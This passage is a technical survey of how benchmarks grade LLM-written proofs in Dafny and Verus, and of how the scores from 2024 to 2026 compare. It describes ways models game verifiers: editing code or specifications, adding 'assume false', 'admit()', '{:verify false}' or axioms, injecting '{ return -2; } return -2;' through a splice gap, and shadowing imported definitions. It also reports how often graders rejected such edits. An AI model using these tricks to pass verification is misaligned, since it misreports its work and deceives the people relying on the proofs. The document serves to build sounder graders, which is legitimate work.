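As worded, this list does not cover the bodies of mathematical functions such as `cnt_dig`, which defines the number of digits in the example from *AutoVerus*. Such a body is ghost code but not a precondition or postcondition, so a model could change the definition without failing either comparison. Strelbytska and colleagues, who use Lynette in their own project, describe a stricter version. Once the proof annotations are removed, function signatures, contracts, executable bodies and the bodies of specification functions must all match the original. A candidate may add proof functions and specification functions but may not delete any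 declaration.

In the main *AutoVerus* experiment, GPT-4o produced 2,637 candidate proofs, and Lynette filtered out 326 of them, or 12.4%, as unsafe. *AutoVerus* defines an unsafe program as one that modifies the code or the specification, but it doesn't count the two separately or report how many edits were harmless. Most of the candidates were intermediate attempts, so 12.4% is not the share of final answers that would have received false credit.

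### What structural comparison can miss

A structural comparison ignores whatever it strips, so the list of removable constructs has to be right. For instance, if a grader strips every `decreases` clause, a model can add `decreases *` to avoid proving termination. If it strips every attribute, the comparison won't detect an added `{:verify false}`.

Treating every attribute as code would be wrong too. When the first two phases of *AutoVerus* fail to find a proof, the tool adds an attribute that lets Verus use facts from outside a loop when it checks the loop body. The attribute changes how much help Verus needs but not the theorem being proved. *AutoVerus* reports that adding this attribute was enough to make five failed proofs succeed. A grader that required every attribute to match the original would reject those five proofs.

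Some Verus-Bench programs state their postconditions as assertions, which also makes edits harder to detect. If a grader removes all assertions from the base program and the candidate before comparing them, the two will match even if the model deleted the assertion it was supposed to prove. The grader could avoid this by requiring the candidate to keep every assertion in the base program. This would restrict the model little, since the reference proof succeeded with those assertions in place.

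New declarations can also change the meaning of existing text. Many Verus files begin with a wildcard import, which brings in every name from a library module. In Rust, a declaration in the file takes precedence over a name imported this way. If a postcondition uses an imported mathematical function, a model could add a specification function with the same name but an easier definition. The postcondition would then look the same but have a different meaning. The rules that Strelbytska and colleagues describe would allow this, because the candidate adds a specification function and deletes nothing. The pseudocode prevents it by rejecting any new declaration whose name already occurs in the base program.

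### Comparing only the specification

Some graders recompute the candidate's specification and compare it with the original. VeruSyn, which generates verified Verus programs as training data, has a published algorithm for this. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* describes it as comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from text. Different texts almost never have the same hash.

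The algorithm parses both programs and, for each function in the original, looks for a function with the same name in the candidate. If there is none, it rejects the candidate. Otherwise, it hashes the two functions' specifications, working up the syntax tree from individual words and symbols, and rejects the candidate if the hashes differ. If every original function passes, the specifications count as compatible.

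The algorithm detects the lemma in which a model deleted the word `ensures`, because the deletion moves two conditions from one part of the syntax tree to another. For `Find`, it would reject the answer that adds a precondition and accept the one that adds a lemma, since it never examines functions that exist only in the candidate. But it would also accept the answer that changes the initialisation, because it does not compare function bodies.

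The algorithm would also accept the endless loop that a model added to `rolling_max`, because the specification was unchanged. A structural comparison would have rejected the loop as an edit to executable code. The VeruSyn team instead relied on the new termination rule in Verus.

Ignoring code changes is reasonable when collecting training data. The models in VeruSyn usually write the program as well as the proof, and a verified program can be a useful example even if its code differs from an earlier draft. A proof-only benchmark supplies the code, so it also needs to compare the submitted code with the original.

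The algorithm also doesn't specify whether a function's specification includes the body of a mathematical definition such as `cnt_dig`. It matches functions by name alone, although different types in a Rust file can have functions with the same name. The `view` function in the paper's example from the key-value store IronKV is a likely case, since many types in a verified system have one.

The printed notation for combining hashes is also ambiguous. The vertical bar probably means that the program joins the hashes in order, but in many programming languages it means a bitwise OR, which sets a bit to 1 if either input has a 1 in that position. A bitwise OR ignores order, so `a <= b` and `b <= a` would have the same hash. After about a dozen nodes, nearly every bit would be 1, and most long specifications would have the same hash.

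Ma and colleagues also re-derive the specification from each submission and compare it with the original. In annotation repair, their audit rejects edits to executable code as well, so it would reject the changed initialisation of `Find`.

A derived specification has to include the contract and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly. For `BinarySearch`, the grader would start with the `requires` and `ensures` clauses, find the name `sorted`, and add the body of that predicate. If the body referred to another definition, the grader would add that too, and continue until it found no new names. Otherwise a model could change the theorem without detection by editing a definition two steps away from the contract.

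### Splicing annotations into a fixed program

The most direct way to protect the given text is to ignore any changes the model makes to it. In a splicing design, the model returns only the missing part, and the grader inserts it into its own copy of the program. Strelbytska and colleagues do this in *TLA-Verus*, where the missing part is the body of one proof function. Ye and colleagues use marked slots in their Lean repositories.

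For `Find`, the grader could request only the text between the `while` line and the loop body. The model would return the two invariants. It could not submit the changed initialisation, the added precondition or the renamed variable, because none of these fits in the gap. The new lemma, though legitimate, would not fit either.

Splicing also makes the models' output much shorter. The *TLA-Verus* tasks average about 47,000 characters in one translation and 55,000 in the other, and most of that text is the same in every task. Strelbytska and colleagues give the shorter output as one reason for their design. They had the same models return whole files on Verus-Bench, where tasks average 619 characters.

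A file can be too long for a model to return in full. Loughridge and colleagues limited each model's output to 4,096 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The longest program in their benchmark, DafnyBench, has 28,736 characters, so a model would have to average about seven characters per token to return it, and code usually averages three or four. Some of the longest tasks were therefore probably impossible to complete, even for a model that could write the proofs.

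### Code injection through a text gap

Splicing is safe only if the inserted text stays within its gap. Suppose a grader pastes the model's answer between the `while` line and the loop body of `BinarySearch` without parsing it first. A model could return `{ return -2; } return -2;`, which gives this program:

```
while low <= high
  { return -2; } return -2;            // the model's text
{
  var mid := (high + low) / 2;         // the original loop body
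  ...
}
return -1;
```

The first pair of braces is now the body of the loop, and the original body has become a separate block that the program never reaches. Every run returns −2, which satisfies both printed postconditions. The file still contains all of the given text in its original order, so a check that nothing was deleted would pass as well.

A grader can block injected code by parsing the language model's answer separately and accepting only loop clauses. Injected code is less of a risk in *TLA-Verus*, because its files describe a mathematical model and contain no implementation. A language model could still write an unproved assumption inside the proof body, so Strelbytska and colleagues also check for such assumptions in every file that verifies.

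### Choosing the insertion points

*TLA-Verus* has one obvious insertion point per task, but an ordinary program has many. In `Find`, a method with only five statements, a model might add clauses to the loop, statements at eight places in the method, or new declarations outside it, for a total of ten possible insertion points. Dafny also allows assertions inside expressions, which adds more.

If the grader allows annotations only where the reference proof had them, it reveals where they belong. Loughridge and colleagues deliberately avoided that hint in DafnyBench. The restriction may also rule out a valid proof that is organised differently. For example, a human author might have proved a fact with an assertion inside the loop, while a model might use a lemma.

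Offering every possible gap avoids both problems but complicates the answer format. The model would have to return a list of numbered positions with the text for each, and a wrong number could make a correct proof fail, so a low score might partly reflect trouble with the format. Whole-file answers avoid the numbering but bring back the copying errors.

A compromise is to let the model return a whole file and have the grader move the annotations into the base program. Lynette already does something similar to merge two imperfect proofs of the same program, as *AutoVerus* describes. It erases the ghost code from both, uses the shared Rust syntax tree to line them up, and combines their annotations one whole invariant, assertion or proof block at a time. This produced correct proofs for 14 tasks for which none of the model's initial attempts was correct.

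The same operation could merge a candidate with the base program. If the grader copied only proof annotations and new lemmas, it would omit the precondition `a.Length == 0`. The verifier would then check the invariant `i == 0` against the original `Find` and reject it because `i` increases during the loop. This method needs no fixed insertion points, but it still depends on a parser that classifies each construct correctly. It also needs the executable code in the two files to match so that the grader can tell where each annotation goes.

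### Verdicts on the five programs

The table gives each design's verdict on the five answers to `Find`. The splicing verdicts apply to a grader that parses the returned text and leaves a gap only for loop clauses. The column for specifications is based on applying VeruSyn's algorithm to Dafny.

| Answer | Text check: original clauses present | Text check: identical list of clauses | Strip and compare | Specification only | Splice |
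|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariants only | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Changed initialisation | accept | accept | reject | accept | impossible to submit |
| Added precondition | accept | reject | reject | reject | impossible to submit |
| New lemma | accept | reject | accept | accept | impossible without another gap |
| Renamed variable | reject | reject | reject | reject | impossible to submit |

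Strip and compare is the only design that gets the first four right without fixed insertion points. The renamed variable fails under every design because `i` appears in the postconditions of `Find`. If a model renamed a local variable, such as `mid` in `BinarySearch`, both text checks and the specification comparison would accept the change, but strip and compare would still reject it.

### Graders for agents

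A coding agent that works in a repository may spread its proof over several files and revise them for hours. Splicing does not suit this workflow, so the grader has to compare the finished files with a trusted copy of the task. The grader must also keep that copy and its own software out of the agent's reach.

Strelbytska and colleagues used such an agent to find the proofs for their dataset. The agent worked on one branch of a repository, and a second language model reviewed the result. A set of scripts called the gatekeeper ran Lynette and the other automatic checks. The agent, the reviewer and the gatekeeper had separate user accounts, and only the gatekeeper's account could merge work into the main branch. The gatekeeper merged a proof only after the automatic checks and the reviewer had both accepted it. The agent therefore couldn't approve its own work, even though it could edit files.

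The order of the checks affects what a benchmark can report. Banerjee and colleagues compare the code before they run the verifier, so they could count every altered program. The *TLA-Verus* evaluation checks for cheating only in files that have already passed the verifier. This protects the score but doesn't measure how often models alter programs and still fail verification.

### Why graders reject harmless edits

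Structural comparison tests whether two programs have the same form, so it can reject an edit that doesn't change what the program does. For example, the 35-billion-parameter model that Ma and colleagues trained once replaced a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop. A strict comparison would reject that program even if its proof were correct.

Graders can safely allow a few kinds of variation. Parsing already removes differences in spacing and comments. To allow renamed local variables, a grader could replace each name with a number based on where the program declares it, so that programs differing only in their local names become identical before they are compared. Names in a method's header need more caution because code in other files may refer to them.

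Even a grader that could recognise every program equivalent to the original would have reason to reject some of them, because equivalent programs can need different proofs. Replacing `(high + low) / 2` with `low + (high - low) / 2` is harmless in Dafny, but Rust's integers have a size limit, so Verus requires a proof that the sum `high + low` cannot exceed it. The rewritten expression doesn't need that part of the proof, because it never produces a number larger than `high`. The edited program is therefore easier to verify, even though it returns the same results whenever the original runs without overflow.

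Requiring the same syntax suits a proof-only benchmark better than requiring the same behaviour, because a grader that accepted a rewrite with the same behaviour would give one model an easier task than another. The syntax requirement penalises models that edit code they were told to leave alone.

Neither *AutoVerus* nor Banerjee and colleagues report how many of the programs they rejected had only harmless edits, so it is unclear how often graders reject a program over a harmless edit. A benchmark could make this easier to judge by reporting altered programs separately from failed proofs.

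Feedback about edits would help models that get several attempts. In the algorithm that Banerjee and colleagues print, the history that the model receives on its next attempt omits the rejected program, so the model cannot learn that it changed something. A grader that compares two syntax trees could return the exact location of any difference in the same way as a verifier error. A model that had renamed a variable by accident could then restore the name and keep its proof.

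## Constructs that make the verifier accept without proof

A model can get an unproved program past the verifier without changing the code or the specification. Dafny and Verus both have constructs that make the verifier accept a fact without proof. These facts are the unproved assumptions in the acceptance rule.

Besides the `BinarySearch` that begins with `assume false`, Loughridge and colleagues print another version without invariants, which has an attribute in its header:

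```
method {:verify false} BinarySearch(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (index: int)
```

Dafny skips verification of a method marked `{:verify false}` and reports no errors for it. As with `assume false`, this proves nothing about the search.

An assumption can also be true and still replace the proof. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* includes an example named `below_threshold`, which returns whether every number in a list `l` is below `t`. Here is the body in shortened form:

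```
for i in 0..l.len() {
    if l[i] >= t { return false; }
}
assume(forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t);   // added by a model
true
```

The proof needs an invariant stating that every element examined so far is below `t`. The model instead assumed the conclusion just before the function returns `true`. The function is correct, and the assumption holds because the loop would otherwise have returned `false`. But with the same line, Verus would also accept a loop that skipped the last element.

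### What the constructs are for

Verified programs depend on unverified hardware, operating systems and libraries, so programmers need a way to state assumptions about them. The program's correctness then depends on those assumptions as well as on the proof, as Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* points out.

`assume` states one fact at one point in the code. *Pragma Assume*, in the manual for the Ada compiler GNAT, gives the example of code that needs an integer type to have at least 64 bits. This cannot be proved from the code because it depends on the machine. Programmers also use `assume` to postpone a difficult proof. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) examined four Dafny code bases at Amazon and found direct uses of `assume false` in two of them.

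`admit()` makes Verus accept the current goal, so a developer can finish the rest of a proof first. An axiom is a lemma without a proof. In Dafny, the `{:axiom}` attribute marks a declaration whose contract the verifier assumes, such as a function that a programmer has specified but not yet written.

The `external_body` attribute makes Verus rely on a function's contract when checking callers, without checking the function's body. *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts*, part of the documentation for HAMR, a tool that generates system code, lists logging helpers and the layer that connects Rust to other languages as typical cases. Only testing exercises such code.

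A programmer can use `assume_specification` to write a separate contract for a function in someone else's library. According to Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code*, the library that comes with Verus includes such contracts for a wide range of Rust's standard functions. Ordinary Verus programs import these contracts automatically, so many verified programs depend on unproved assumptions that their programmers never wrote.

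Even `{:verify false}` has a legitimate use. One DafnyBench program, taken from the Dafny compiler's tests, applies it to a function that calls itself forever. The function could never verify, but the test only needs to check that it compiles.

### Why structural comparison does not detect them

A structural comparison strips proof text before comparing two programs, so it also strips any assumption inside that text. Strelbytska and colleagues explain that Lynette ignores proof bodies so that a model can prove a lemma in any way. A proof block containing only `admit();` would therefore pass the comparison. A new lemma marked as an axiom would also pass, because the comparison allows new lemmas.

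Checking for assumptions has to be a separate step. The Verus guide recommends a "cheat checker" to anyone who uses language models to write proofs, and warns that models often cheat when a proof is difficult. Its list of cheats includes `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` and axioms, along with changes to the code or the specification.

### Assumptions that the programmer wrote

The simplest check would reject any program that contains one of these constructs. This fails for several DafnyBench tasks, because the original authors used them too. One program has a method named `add_by_one`, which adds `y` to `x` by repeatedly adding one. A second method, `bar`, spells out how a verifier treats that loop. Here is the main part of `bar` as the model receives it, shortened and with new comments:

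```
i, r := *, *;                    // give both variables arbitrary values
assume i <= y && r == x + i;     // assume the loop invariant
if i < y {
  r := r + 1;                    // one pass through the loop
  i := i + 1;
                                 // assertions stood here: deleted
  assume false;                  // stop checking this branch
}
return r;
```

In the original, the deleted assertions made Dafny prove that the invariant still held after one pass. The branch then ended with `assume false`, because the arbitrary starting values already covered every later pass. This use is sensible, although the same statement makes the proof of `BinarySearch` vacuous.

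The model has to add two invariants to `add_by_one` and leave `bar`, which contains an `assume`, unchanged. A grader that banned `assume` would reject every answer that did this, including the reference proof. At least two other DafnyBench programs contain assumptions of this kind, and a ban on `{:verify false}` would reject the compiler test.

An older Dafny option, `/noCheating:1`, makes the verifier treat every assumption as an assertion it must prove. This would not help with `bar`, because nothing before the assumed invariant proves that it holds for arbitrary values of `i` and `r`.

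Verus benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. VeruSAGE-Bench supplies many functions without their proofs, so a ban on `external_body` would make many of its tasks impossible.

### The net-new rule

Strelbytska and colleagues instead reject only "net-new" assumptions, which appear in the candidate but not in the task. Their software ignores comments, which matters for a program like `add_by_one`, where several comments contain the word "assume". It also detects less direct uses, such as an assumption inside a macro.

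VeruSyn follows the same principle. It compares the assumption keywords in the program the model received with those in the program it returned, to check whether the model added any. The keywords include `assert(false)`, which is a questionable choice. Verus has to prove an assertion, so `assert(false)` succeeds only where the known facts already contradict each other. People use it to show that a case cannot occur, so a grader that rejected every new instance would reject some valid proofs.

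A safe version of the rule has to compare what each assumption states and where it appears. An `assume false` in `bar` should not permit a model to add one to `add_by_one`. The grader could enforce this by treating assumptions as fixed text, like executable code, and keeping them when it strips the two programs. Any assumption that a model adds, moves or rewords would then appear as a difference. The grader would also have to check proof blocks and new lemmas for assumptions, since the comparison otherwise skips them.

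The appropriate check depends on the construct:

| Construct | What the verifier accepts without proof | Check |
|---|---|---|
| `assume` | one fact | compare the wording and position with the base program |
| `admit()` | the current goal | compare the position with the base program |
| Axiom, or a lemma with no body | a whole lemma | reject any that the base program lacks |
| `external_body` | that a function's body meets its contract | compare the attribute on given functions, and reject it on new ones |
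| `assume_specification` | the contract of a function defined elsewhere | compare across every file in the project |
| `{:verify false}` | everything about one declaration | keep this attribute when stripping, and reject it on new declarations |

The check on `assume_specification` has to cover the whole project because, according to Verus' *assume_specification*, the contract can be in a different module or package from the function. The `external` attribute makes Verus ignore an item completely. It is less useful for avoiding a proof because Verus reports an error if verified code refers to the item.

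The proof language Lean records which axioms each proof depends on, so a grader can compare that record with a list of permitted axioms instead of searching the text. But Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others, so somebody still has to decide which ones to permit.

### Vacuous proofs

A program may also verify for an empty reason when it contains none of these constructs. Suppose the specification of a method that takes an integer `n` includes this line:

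```
requires 0 < n < 1
```

No integer satisfies the precondition, so the verifier can prove any postcondition, even `ensures false`. It proves a postcondition Q from a precondition P by using the solver to check that no values make P true and Q false. When no value makes P true, this check passes whatever Q is. Such a proof is called vacuous.

Comparing specifications would detect the line if a model had added it. But if the benchmark's own specification contains the contradiction, every grader described so far would accept the result, because the code, specification and assumptions would all match the base program. The theorem would still establish nothing about what the program does.

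Strelbytska and colleagues found a real example in a protocol for choosing a leader among several computers. The property to prove, `Agreement`, states that no two computers are leaders in the same term. A computer must become a candidate before it can become the leader, but the step that makes it a candidate contains two instructions about the set of messages. One adds a request for votes, and the other removes a message that the computer has just handled. Each specifies the complete new contents of the set, and the two conflict whenever there is more than one computer. In that case no computer can become a candidate, so none can become the leader and `Agreement` is trivially true.

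The same specification includes the property that some computer eventually becomes the leader. This property is false for three or more computers, which exposes the fault. A benchmark builder can look for vacuity by checking that the system can do something, as well as that it does nothing wrong.

*TLA-Verus* also discarded tasks that Verus could prove with an empty proof body, which it classed as trivial or vacuous. It discarded 145 of the 6,070 tasks that its conventional program translated and 1,235 of the 13,608 that its translation agent judged provable. This test removes a task only if the solver finds the proof unaided, so it would not remove one like `Agreement`, whose proof needs an invariant.

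### Static coverage in Dafny

Tomb and Joshi built a more general test for vacuous proofs into Dafny. It uses information that the solver can provide whenever it finds a proof. To prove a goal G from assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the verifier asks the solver to satisfy this formula:

A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ ∧ ¬G

When no values satisfy the formula, the solver can also return an unsatisfiable core, which is a set of the formula's parts that already conflict with one another. Tomb and Joshi label each assumption and goal so that Dafny can trace the core back to lines in the program.

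If the goal is missing from the core, the assumptions contradict each other, so the proof is vacuous. If an assumption is missing, the proof did not need it. If an assignment is missing, either the specification does not constrain that line of code or the program never reaches it. Tomb and Joshi call the parts in the core "covered", by analogy with lines of code that a test executes.

The main example is a function with the `{:axiom}` attribute that searches part of a sequence. Its contract states that the result lies strictly between two given positions, `beg` and `end`. A method calls it on the sequence [42, 43] with positions 0 and 1. No integer lies strictly between them, so the contract is contradictory for this call. Dafny then proves that the element found equals 45, which isn't in the sequence, and reports no errors. With the coverage analysis switched on, Dafny adds the warning "proved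 using contradictory assumptions". The same analysis can detect a contradictory precondition, because the postconditions would be missing from the core.

The team ran the analysis on the four code bases, which had 22,792 proof goals in total. Adding up the published counts gives these causes:

| Cause of the warning | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary precondition or assumption | 270 |
| Unnecessary assertion | 267 |
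| Contradiction in Dafny's own background axioms | 69 |
| Impossible case in a proof or specification | 40 |
| Intentional proof by contradiction | 31 |
| Direct use of `assume false` | 17 |
| Run-time test of a fact already proved | 9 |
| Unreachable code | 2 |

All 69 warnings about background axioms came from one project and exposed an error in Dafny, which its developers have since fixed. The acceptance rule depends on a sound verifier, but here the verifier itself was supplying contradictory assumptions.

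An older method, smoke testing, inserts `assert false` at various points and reports any that the verifier can prove. On the one project where Tomb and Joshi could compare the methods, smoke testing produced 2,897 warnings, compared with 78 from coverage analysis, and took about 30% longer.

Coverage analysis increased total solving time by 20% to 73%, although the typical query took about as long as before. Failed verifications rose from 6 to 28, because the labels change the formula and some proofs are sensitive to small changes. To avoid rejecting valid proofs, a grader should run the ordinary verifier first and use coverage analysis only for warnings.

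The warnings can miss a vacuously proved goal, because the solver doesn't always return the smallest possible core and may include the goal by chance. A legitimate proof by contradiction also triggers a warning, which programmers can silence with the attribute `{:contradiction}`.

Benchmark builders could avoid most of these difficulties by running the analysis on the reference proofs. If a candidate has the same code and specification as the base program and adds no assumptions, any contradiction in its contract was already in the base program. Builders can repair or remove tasks with contradictory contracts before any model attempts them.

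Coverage analysis cannot replace the search for new assumptions. The line the model added to `below_threshold` contradicts nothing, and the proof depends on it, so the analysis would count it as covered.

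## Scores from 2024 to 2026 and what they measure

A proof-only score is the share of tasks on which a model's answer passed the grader. On DafnyBench, the best scores rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to about 95% in 2026. Better models account for only part of the increase, because researchers also changed the tasks, the number of attempts and the graders.

### DafnyBench scores

Loughridge and colleagues gave each of five models up to ten attempts per program. After a failed attempt, the model received Dafny's error message and tried again. Claude 3 Opus did best, succeeding on 67.8% of the programs.

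Bursuc and colleagues re-evaluated the benchmark in 2025 in a study of "vericoding", or writing formally verified code. *ATLAS* (2025), a paper on generating verified Dafny programs as training data, cites their result for Claude Opus 4.1 as 89.2%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* also gives about 89% for the best single model, and about 96% for the union of the models. The union counts a program as solved if any of the models solved it, so comparing it with the 67.8% for Claude 3 Opus alone would exaggerate the progress.

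The 2026 scores come from two teams. Banerjee and colleagues ran two Claude models inside DafnyPro. Ma and colleagues tested newer Claude models on 129 programs that they had held back from training. Their version of the task also deletes termination measures and lemma calls.

| Year | Model | Attempts | What the grader protects | Score | Share solved of programs that need annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
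| 2024 | none | – | – | 26.9% | 0% |
| 2024 | CodeLlama 7B | 10 | contract clauses; two bans on skipping proof | 28.0% | 2% |
| 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | same | 44.0% | 24% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 10 | same | 59.3% | 45% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | same | 59.8% | 45% |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 10 | same | 67.8% | 56% |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | – | 89.2% | 85% |
| 2025 | union of several models | – | – | 96% | 95% |
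| 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with DafnyPro | 10 | code and contracts | 85.7% | 80% |
| 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DafnyPro | 10 | code and contracts | 86.2% | 81% |
| 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one session of up to 20 turns | code, specification, no new assumptions | 90.7% of 129 | different tasks |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | one session of up to 20 turns | same | 95.4% of 129 | different tasks |

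### Correcting for programs that need no annotations

The last column removes the effect of the 208 DafnyBench programs that verify with nothing added. Let s be a model's score and b the share of programs that need no annotations. A model that passes all of those has solved s − b of the benchmark by adding annotations, out of a possible 1 − b. So its success rate on the programs that require work is:

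(s − b) / (1 − b)

For Claude 3 Opus, s is 67.8% and b is 208/782, or 26.6%, so the formula gives 41.2/73.4, or about 56%. Loughridge and colleagues report a slightly higher baseline of 26.9%, which gives the same rounded result.

The correction matters most for weak models. Almost all of CodeLlama's 28.0%, which is a little under half of Claude 3 Opus's score, comes from programs that Dafny could verify unaided. *ATLAS* reports 32.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 Coder before further training, which corresponds to only 8% of the programs that need annotations. Training on the *ATLAS* data raised the model's raw score to 55.8% and its corrected score fivefold, to 40%.

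The formula assumes that a model passes every program that needs no help, but a model can fail one by adding a false invariant or miscopying the code. If Claude 3 Opus had failed ten of these 208 programs, it would have had to solve 58% of the programs that do need help to reach the same total. The corrected figures are therefore lower bounds. The DafnyPro figures are also approximate, because Banerjee and colleagues used repaired programs and a newer version of Dafny.

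### Verus scores

In the original *AutoVerus* experiments, GPT-4o alone solved 67 of the 150 Verus-Bench tasks (45%), and the *AutoVerus* tool solved 137 (91%). Verus-Bench excludes programs that needed no annotations, so these scores need no baseline correction.

Strelbytska and colleagues tested eleven models on Verus-Bench and on both translations of their 40 TLA-Verus tasks. They drew three independent samples per task and allowed up to ten verifier runs in each, with the error messages returned to the model. Here are eight of the models:

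| Model | Verus-Bench, pass@3 | Verus-Bench, share of samples that passed | TLA-Verus, conventional translation, pass@3 | TLA-Verus, agent translation, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 94.2% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol-pro | 97.3% | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok-4.5 | 95.3% | 90.4% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.7% | 75.6% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
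| GPT-5.6-terra | 85.3% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.7% | 57.6% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.3% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% |

A model can score well on short functions and still do poorly on longer tasks. DeepSeek-R1 solved three-quarters of Verus-Bench but only five to seven of the 40 TLA-Verus tasks. Properties requiring that something eventually happens were the hardest in TLA-Verus. In the conventional translation, the eleven models together solved 58 of 110 such cases, compared with 73 to 76 for each of the other three kinds of property.

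Low scores partly reflect the models' unfamiliarity with Verus. Strelbytska and colleagues examined the final submission in every sample from tasks that a model never solved. On Verus-Bench, 48% of these submissions had syntax errors and 23% had type errors, such as using a mathematical integer in executable code. Only 17% reached proof checking and failed because Verus could not establish an obligation. For gpt-oss-120b, 69% had syntax errors, so its 29.3% score is weak evidence of whether it could have found the invariants.

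*AutoVerus* solved 91% of Verus-Bench but only 20% of VeruSAGE-Bench, whose tasks come from complete systems. Yang and colleagues note that this agrees with the findings for RepoVBench, the other benchmark drawn from a large project. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 81% of VeruSAGE-Bench, and the same model solved 92% of 74 tasks from HumanEval-Verus, a collection of short exercises.

Claude Opus 4.5's success rates on VeruSAGE-Bench ranged from 83% to 100% across eight groups of tasks. The average, weighted by group size, was about 94% over 827 tasks. Including the other 22 tasks, the overall rate must be between 91% and 94%. The average cost was about $14 per task. In the group with the lowest success rate, the average task cost $32.87 and took almost 23 minutes.

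### Why the scores are not strictly comparable

DafnyPro's 86.2% is 18 points above Claude 3 Opus's score, but the two are not directly comparable because the base programs had changed. Repairing the 70 broken programs raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 3.58 points (28 programs) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 3.96 points (31 programs). Removing bad invariants added about three points for each model.

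The largest gain, 10 to 11 points, came from eight proof hints that an expert wrote in advance. One hint is that Dafny may need an explicit assertion that an array's full contents equal its contents up to its length. The hints are not specific to any program, but they are human knowledge that the earlier models did not receive.

Subtracting all three contributions leaves about 69% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to Claude 3 Opus's 2024 score. The subtraction assumes that the gains are additive. The older score may also include some programs with altered code, which DafnyPro would have rejected. Even so, most of the improvement over 2024 seems to come from the repairs and the software around the model.

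Retries have a similarly large effect. Claude 3 Opus solved about 54% of DafnyBench on its first attempt, and error messages and nine further attempts raised its score to 67.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model in *ATLAS* scored 55.8% on its first attempt and 56.9% with five. *ATLAS* describes this model as surpassing Claude 3 Opus, which is true for first attempts but not when its five attempts are compared with Claude 3 Opus's ten.

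The labels for retries are inconsistent too. Pass@k normally refers to independent samples, but *ATLAS* lists the CodeLlama result from Loughridge and colleagues as pass@10, although they ran the ten attempts in sequence, each informed by the last error. Ma and colleagues count a session as one sample, even though the model can run the verifier repeatedly within it. *AxDafny* gives earlier DafnyBench results as context for its own, including single-attempt scores and the score from DafnyPro, which used ten attempts and repaired programs.

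Whether a task is possible can depend on the verifier version. Strelbytska and colleagues used a single Verus release from April 2026 for their experiments because Verus changes its syntax between releases. With a later version, every TLA-Verus task fails to compile regardless of the proof.

Edit checks can also change a score by several points. GPT-5.6-terra scored 85% on Verus-Bench, failing 22 tasks with three samples for each. In 18 of those 66 samples (27%), Verus accepted the final program but the grader rejected it for changing the code or specification. Those 18 samples came from between 6 and 18 tasks, so the model would have scored between 89% and 97% without the check.

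Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro had no submissions rejected for edits on the tasks they failed, so leaving out the check for edits would have distorted the ranking as well as the scores. On TLA-Verus, where a model returns only a proof body, rejected edits accounted for at most 1% of failed samples.

The effect of the check also depends on what happens after a rejection. For GPT-5.6-terra, the other 73% of failed samples used all ten verifier runs, which suggests that a rejected edit ended the sample immediately. In Ma and colleagues' sessions, a model could read why the audit rejected its program and submit again.

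### Saturation

Verus-Bench is saturated, meaning that the strongest models solve so many of its tasks that it can no longer distinguish between them. Claude Opus 5 solved 149 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 148, a difference too small to show which is stronger. Scores further down the table still vary widely, so the benchmark remains useful for smaller models.

Single-sample pass rates and costs separate the leading models better than pass@3 scores do. Claude Opus 5 passed 99.3% of individual samples and Claude Sonnet 5 passed 94.2%, so Sonnet 5 needed retries more often. The full Verus-Bench run cost $167 for GPT-5.6-sol-pro and $17 for Grok-4.5, though their pass@3 scores were only two points apart.

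Two models already had perfect scores on TLA-Verus when it appeared. Because it has only 40 tasks, a model that fails 7% of similar tasks would still have about a 5% chance of solving them all. The benchmark also leaves out every property that the team's own search could not prove, so a perfect score is little evidence that a model could prove those.

Models have slightly more room to improve on DafnyBench, where Claude Opus 4.7 solved 123 of the 129 held-out programs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 117. The models may have recalled some published solutions instead of working out the proofs, and pass-or-fail scores don't show which they did.

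### Giving credit for partial proofs

Most benchmarks give no credit for an unfinished proof, even if it lacks only one assertion. Ma and colleagues trained their models with a graded score based on the share of proof obligations that an answer establishes, but they report their final results as pass or fail.

Their software sorts obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as array bounds), loop invariants and termination. It counts the obligations in each category before a model starts, so the model cannot improve its score by adding easy ones, such as the invariant `true`.

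For a given category, let N be this fixed count, e the number of failures that the verifier reports, and w the category's weight. The obligation ratio, Ω, is a weighted average over the categories in which N is above zero:

Ω = Σ w·r / Σ w, where r = max(0, N − e) / N

In annotation repair, invariants have a weight of 1, postconditions 0.5 and the other categories 0.25. Invariants count most because the code is already correct, so a failed postcondition usually means an invariant is missing or wrong. A program that does not compile gets zero.

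#### Hidden probes

The base program has no invariants, so the specification alone cannot determine which ones a proof should establish. Ma and colleagues therefore use hidden probes, which are annotations from the reference proof that the model never sees. The software inserts each probe as an assertion at its original position in the model's answer and tests whether the model's own annotations are enough to prove it. A differently worded invariant passes if it implies the probe.

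The software inserts probes as assertions rather than loop invariants, because a probe inserted as an invariant could be used in its own proof. In a test with deliberately empty annotations, most probes passed as invariants. The pass rate with assertions was about a third as high.

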